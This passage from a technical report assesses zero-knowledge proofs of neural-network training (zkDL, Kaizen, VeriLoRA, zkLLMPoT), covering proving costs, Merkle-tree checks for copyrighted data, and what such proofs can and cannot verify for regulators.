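With $T'=1$, the prover merges the layers within a single step, which makes proving about eight times faster. Merging 16 steps makes it another seven times faster. Beyond 16 steps, proving time stops falling because the merged proof already fills the GPU's memory and a longer span can't add more parallel work.

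The sizes per step keep shrinking as more steps are merged. Multiplying them by the number of steps gives a total proof size of about 12 kB for one step and 34 kB for 1,024 steps. The commitments grow faster, from 270 kB to about 8.9 MB in total. This is a factor of 33, close to the square root of 1,024, as expected from Hyrax's square arrangement.

Verification is slow. It takes about as long as proving for spans of up to 16 steps, and more than three minutes for 1,024 steps. This is probably because of Hyrax, whose verifier does work that grows with the square root of the tensor's size. The measurements for long spans fit this, since verifying 1,024 steps takes about 31 times as long as verifying one, and the square root of 1,024 is 32. A regulator who had the data could rerun the training much faster than they could check the proof, so zkDL's only advantage over rerunning is secrecy.

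Batch size has little effect on these figures, probably because they depend mostly on the number of weights. Each step has 10.5 million weights and as many weight gradients whatever the batch size, but only about half a million pre-activations at batch size 64. This explanation is an inference, and the 48 digits that come with each pre-activation and each incoming gradient weaken it, because their number grows with batch size. In the first draft, by Sun and Zhang, however, proving time for a two-layer network with 33 million parameters rose from 11 seconds at batch size 64 to 25 seconds at 128.

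### What the figures imply for a training run

The following estimates use the measured costs per step.

- **One epoch.** A pass through the 50,000 images takes 782 steps at batch size 64. At 0.86 seconds per step, proving it takes about 11 minutes. Without merging it would take more than ten hours.
- **Memory.** The proof covers the weights at every step, so a span of 1,024 steps involves 1,024 copies of them. At 4 bytes per weight, that is about 43 GB, while an A100 has 40 or 80 GB of memory. Stored as 255-bit field elements, the copies would take eight times as much.
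- **Overhead.** One training step needs roughly 4 billion additions and multiplications. At its peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic, about 19.5 trillion operations per second, an A100 would finish in 0.2 milliseconds. Proving takes about 4,000 times as long.

In practice, training runs below peak speed, particularly with a network this small, so the experiment's actual overhead was probably lower. But against the A100's 16-bit peak, which is 16 times higher, the ratio would be about 65,000. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimate of about 500,000 for such proofs, though they argue that a different design could avoid most of that overhead.

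A span of 1,024 steps covers only about 1.3 epochs here. For a longer run, the prover would produce several merged proofs, each starting from the committed weights where the previous one ended, and the verifier would have to check them all. Other designs avoid this. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents Kaizen, which doesn't require the prover to fix the number of iterations in advance. By late 2026, developers could also fold the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for a whole run, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

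### Comparisons and conflicting figures

The experiment on merged proofs compares zkDL only with its own proofs without merging, so the table measures the benefit of FAC4DNN well but not how zkDL compares with other systems. *zkLLMPoT* compares the resources that training proofs require, but it doesn't include zkDL either.

zkDL's own figures also vary between documents. In the first draft, Sun and Zhang reported a proof for a 16-layer network with over 200 million parameters in under a minute per step. They used two 32-core server processors and no GPU. The merged proof was under 30 kB, compared with 200 to 300 kB for proofs made layer by layer. The later version reports under a second per step on a GPU, for a network about a twentieth of the size. The University of Waterloo project page gives "just 1 minute per update" for a network of 10 million parameters. None of the documents explains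 these differences, so anyone citing a speed for zkDL should give the network, the hardware and the aggregation span along with it.

The first draft also reports timings for a feature for copyright owners. The developer arranges hashes of its training examples in a Merkle tree, a structure that allows short proofs that an item is or isn't in a set. Building the tree for CIFAR-10 took ten minutes with the hash function SHA-256. Checking 1,000 images then took 53 milliseconds when none were in the training set and 17 seconds when all of them were. The method finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes an image's hash.

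### The released code

The public code can't reproduce the training results. Version 1.0.0, which Sun and colleagues released in October 2023, proves inference only, and only for fully connected networks with ReLU. Users can load their own networks from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. The demonstration network has 18 million parameters, and proving a batch of 256 examples is expected to take 0.075 to 0.15 seconds on a modern GPU. The list of future work includes restoring proofs of training and merging proofs across layers.

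As of January 2024, Sun and colleagues had last updated the repository in mid-November 2023, a few weeks before the rewrite that introduced merging across training steps. Sun has since ended the project. He writes on the University of Waterloo page that the cryptography still has too much overhead compared with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and that fixing this would take "revolutionary advancements in cryptography".

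## Could such a proof verify an AI developer's training claims?

A regulator who accepts a zkDL proof knows that the committed final weights came from the committed starting weights and data by the agreed procedure. The proof does not establish what the data contain, where the starting weights came from, which other models the developer trained, or which model the public is using.

### What the data contain

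The commitment ties the developer to a specific set of training data but does not reveal what the data are. If a developer commits to a million pirated pictures and trains on them by the agreed procedure, its proof is still valid.

Copyright owners can at least use Sun and Zhang's Merkle tree to search the data for their own work. Each node of the tree holds a hash of the two nodes below it, so the hash at the top (the root) fixes everything underneath. The developer commits to each training item without randomness, so anyone with the same item gets the same commitment. The binary digits of the commitment's hash are the item's address in the tree. The developer cuts off any branch that contains no items and marks the end as empty.

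Suppose the addresses have three digits and the training items sit at 000, 010 and 011. The branch under 1 is empty. The owner of a picture with the address 101 receives the empty marker for that branch and the hash of the other branch, computes the root from them, and compares it with the published root. If the roots match, no training item has an address starting with 1, so the picture isn't in the training set. To hide a picture in the branch under 1, the developer would have to break the hash function.

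The owner also needs to know that the tree holds the data the developer trained on. The regulator therefore recomputes the root from the commitments to the training items and signs the root together with the committed weights. It can do this without seeing the items.

On CIFAR-10, confirming that an item is absent takes 0.05 milliseconds on average, compared with 14 seconds to scan the whole committed dataset. Confirming that an item is present takes longer with SHA-256 because its path runs through all 256 levels of the tree, while the path for an absent item usually reaches an empty branch after about 16 levels in a tree of 50,000 items. The answers are exact, whereas the attacks Sun and Zhang cite, which use a model's behavior to guess whether it trained on an item, are right at most 63.7% of the time on the same dataset.

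Exact matching is also the main weakness. If the developer trained on a resized, cropped or recompressed copy of a picture, the owner gets a valid proof that the original is absent. Developers routinely resize and crop images before training, so this could happen without intent to deceive. A perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar values, would catch some of these copies, but it would also produce false matches, and the developer would have to prove that it had computed the hashes correctly.

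A regulator could also ask for evidence of where the data came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) has the developer commit to the sources, preprocessing and licenses of its data as well. This helps most if the licensor signs the license record, because a developer could falsify records it writes itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for oracles, which can prove that a program fetched data from a particular website but not that the data is correct.

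### Starting weights, batch order and other runs

The settings the parties agree on in zkDL do not include the starting weights or the order of the data. A developer could therefore commit to a model it had already trained on stolen data as the starting point, then prove that it correctly ran a few training steps on licensed data. The proof would be valid, even though the final weights would be almost the same as those of the model trained on stolen data.

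A developer training a model from scratch could try thousands of random seeds and keep the one whose result it liked best. Preventing this takes little extra work. The verifier supplies the seed after the developer has committed to its data, and both parties derive the starting weights and the batch order from it. For fine-tuning, where a developer adapts an existing model, Akgül and colleagues have the proof start from a public model that anyone can examine.

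A seed doesn't help with runs the developer never mentions. A developer that trained 20 models could submit a proof for only the one that looks best. A rule limiting the total computing power used for training would have the same problem, because the regulator would need evidence about all of the developer's chips, which no proof about a committed run can supply.

### Whether the public gets the committed model

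A proof of inference can link the committed weights to the deployed model. Sun and Zhang intended that, once the regulator has endorsed these weights, the developer could use such a proof to show that particular answers came from them.

Since zkLLM takes up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter model, a regulator would have to check a sample of answers. If the developer used a different model for 1% of its answers, checking 300 at random would have a 95% chance of exposing this and would take about three days of proving. The regulator has to pick the sample after the answers have gone out. Otherwise, the developer could use the committed model for those answers only.

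### Later proofs of training

Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, avoids zkDL's slow verification by using recursion. The proof for each training step shows that the step was correct and that the prover had a valid proof for the previous step. The verifier therefore only has to check the latest proof to verify every step so far. The prover does more work, because each new proof must also cover the checking of the previous one. Kaizen reduces this extra work with commitments that the prover can combine.

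In the 2024 preprint, Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, at a batch size of 16. That was 43 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs. The published version takes 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, according to the comparison in *zkLLMPoT*. The proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps it covers. But at 882 seconds per step and a batch size of 16, proving one pass through 50,000 images would take 32 days.

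In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a system for proving that a language model was fine-tuned as claimed. The system, since renamed VeriLoRA, covers LoRA, a common shortcut that freezes the model's weight matrices and trains pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to the frozen ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, two thin matrices of width 8 have 65,536 entries in total. The prover still has to cover a forward and a backward pass through the whole model, so Liao and colleagues extend zkLLM's lookups to the gradients of functions such as softmax and SwiGLU.

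On an A100, proving one training step on a single example took 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter one, plus several minutes for commitments. The same step without a proof took 0.89 seconds for the smaller model, so proving took about 140 times as long. The ratio would probably be higher with larger batches, because ordinary training on one example at a time leaves much of the GPU idle. At 249 seconds per example, proving training on 10,000 examples would take 29 days for the larger model.

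Other proofs skip the individual training steps. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that the trained model is close to the best possible one for its data. This suits models such as logistic regression, where training has a single best solution, but deep networks generally have many. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) describes proofs that limit how a fine-tuned model differs from its base, such as the size of the change, its rank or the number of weights affected. A regulator that had already examined the base model might find this useful. However, a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behavior, and so can a low-rank one, which is why developers fine-tune models with LoRA.

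### Proving a score instead of the training

*zkLLMPoT* leaves out training altogether and proves how well the finished model does on a test. The protocol has four steps.

1. The auditor chooses a score and the range of acceptable values.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The developer proves the committed model's score on those texts.

If the developer knew the texts before committing, it could train the model on them. The usual score is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. To test fairness, the auditor could instead compare the losses on texts about two groups of people. The auditor could also measure the loss on a single text, where a very low value suggests that the model memorized it. This memorization test might help a copyright owner whose work the developer had slightly altered, although the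 evidence would only be statistical.

In a test on 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. These times are sums of separate benchmarks of the model's main operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof could take longer. They also exclude committing to the weights, which only has to happen once and takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models.

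The table compares the four systems. They ran on different networks and hardware, so the times give only a rough idea of scale.

| System | What the proof covers | Parameters | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | A fixed span of training steps | 10.5 million | 0.86 s per step | 0.19 s per step |
| Kaizen | All training steps so far | 10.1 million | 882 s per step | 0.13 s in total |
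| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on one example | 13 billion | 249 s | 3.7 s |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

zkLLMPoT is so much cheaper because it gives up the original claim. Its proof covers neither the data nor the training procedure, so a developer that trained on stolen books could pass. So could a developer that planted a backdoor, unless one of the auditor's texts happened to trigger it. The paper warns against reading a certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

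But the auditor does learn how the model performs, which a proof of training can't show. For a regulator concerned with dangerous capabilities, this information may be more useful than a record of correct gradient steps, though it doesn't help much with the copyright and privacy disputes that motivated zkDL.

### Fixed-point proofs and floating-point training

Developers normally train in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result in proportion to its size. zkDL proves an exact computation in fixed-point arithmetic. A developer therefore can't use it to prove how a model was trained in floating point, and would have to train the model again in fixed point. zkLLMPoT has a milder version of this problem, because it proves the score of a copy of the model with weights rounded to integers, and the developer may deploy the original.

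*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of GKR in which both prover and verifier may round. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose claimed result is within one threshold of the exact result, and almost always rejects a result that is off by more than a second, larger threshold.

Das and colleagues set the margin of error for each of GKR's checks by working backward from the final check, so that a large error at the start almost certainly stays above the margin at every later step. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could shrink its error a little in every round until it fit within the margin. They also draw the verifier's random challenges from the complex numbers of absolute value 1, where they can bound the rounding errors.

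The work is theoretical and would be difficult to apply to training. The number of digits that Das and colleagues can prove sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the computation, and a training run is thousands of steps deep. The prover could commit to the weights after each step and prove the steps separately, as zkDL does. But a dishonest developer would then have a small margin at every step, and might use it to push the weights gradually in a direction it wanted. ReLU would also need separate treatment.

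### Will the costs keep falling?

Sun's reasons for ending the project include the cryptographic overhead and a lack of people. He writes on the University of Waterloo page that after more than a year he couldn't finish the remaining work alone or with a few collaborators. That work included a counterpart to PyTorch that computes in finite fields and on elliptic curves, and better ways of adapting models to fixed-point arithmetic without losing accuracy. He also thinks a breakthrough in cryptography is necessary, but says that making it is probably not his job because his expertise is mainly in machine learning.

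He is pessimistic about overhead because, with the standard method, multiplying two 255-bit numbers takes about 250 times as much work as multiplying two 16-bit numbers. Better parallel code doesn't reduce this work. Smaller fields would, but a designer would then have to replace zkDL's commitments, which need a large prime to be secure.

Polyhedra, which develops proof software, is more optimistic. It reports proving inference by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 150 seconds per token on a single processor thread, and expects significant improvement within 12 to 24 months from specialized hardware and from splitting proofs among machines. Its compiler, zkPyTorch, turns ordinary PyTorch models into programs that its software can prove, which is part of what Sun wanted. However, both products are for inference, not training, and the company has an interest in optimistic forecasts.

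Kaizen's improvement from 22 to 15 minutes per step also suggests that better engineering can still make proving faster. But if proving takes about 4,000 times as long as training, as in the rough estimate for zkDL, halving that ratio every year would take 12 years to close the gap. A tenfold improvement every year would take less than four. Faster chips alone don't help much if they speed up training as much as proving.

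### Other ways to check a developer's claims

A regulator could avoid most of the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof by rerunning parts of the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2023 protocol by Choi and colleagues that builds on proof of learning to verify "training transcripts". As with proof of learning, the regulator would need access to the data and weights, even if it reran the training inside the developer's own facility.

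Secure hardware can keep the data hidden with much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Allen and colleagues describe trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of a chip that can conceal a program and its inputs while certifying what the program did. But the regulator has to trust the chip's design and its resistance to tampering, which is hard to do when the developer keeps the chip in its own building. With a zero-knowledge proof, the regulator has to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof.

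*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists zero-knowledge proofs among the methods for confidential audits, but the method it describes as potentially "highly applicable" to international agreements is confidential computing, which relies on secure hardware. It also cites a proposal by Petrie and Aarne to combine network taps with tamper-resistant enclosures around the hardware. Such equipment might also reveal undeclared training runs if the regulator knew where all the chips were.

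zkDL can only verify a training run that the developer declares, but inspectors could help find undeclared runs by counting chips and asking what each one is doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical solutions aren't yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centers, can often substitute for them. They focus on treaties between countries but note that the same methods could apply to companies under domestic law.

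No developer could comply today with a law that required a step-by-step proof of a large language model's training. *zkLLMPoT* calls proving every backward pass at that scale "impractical with current techniques", and Allen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that integrating AI with cryptographic tools was still at a very early stage. A regulator could more realistically ask for a proof of a small fine-tuning run or a model's test score, and use inspections for the rest.
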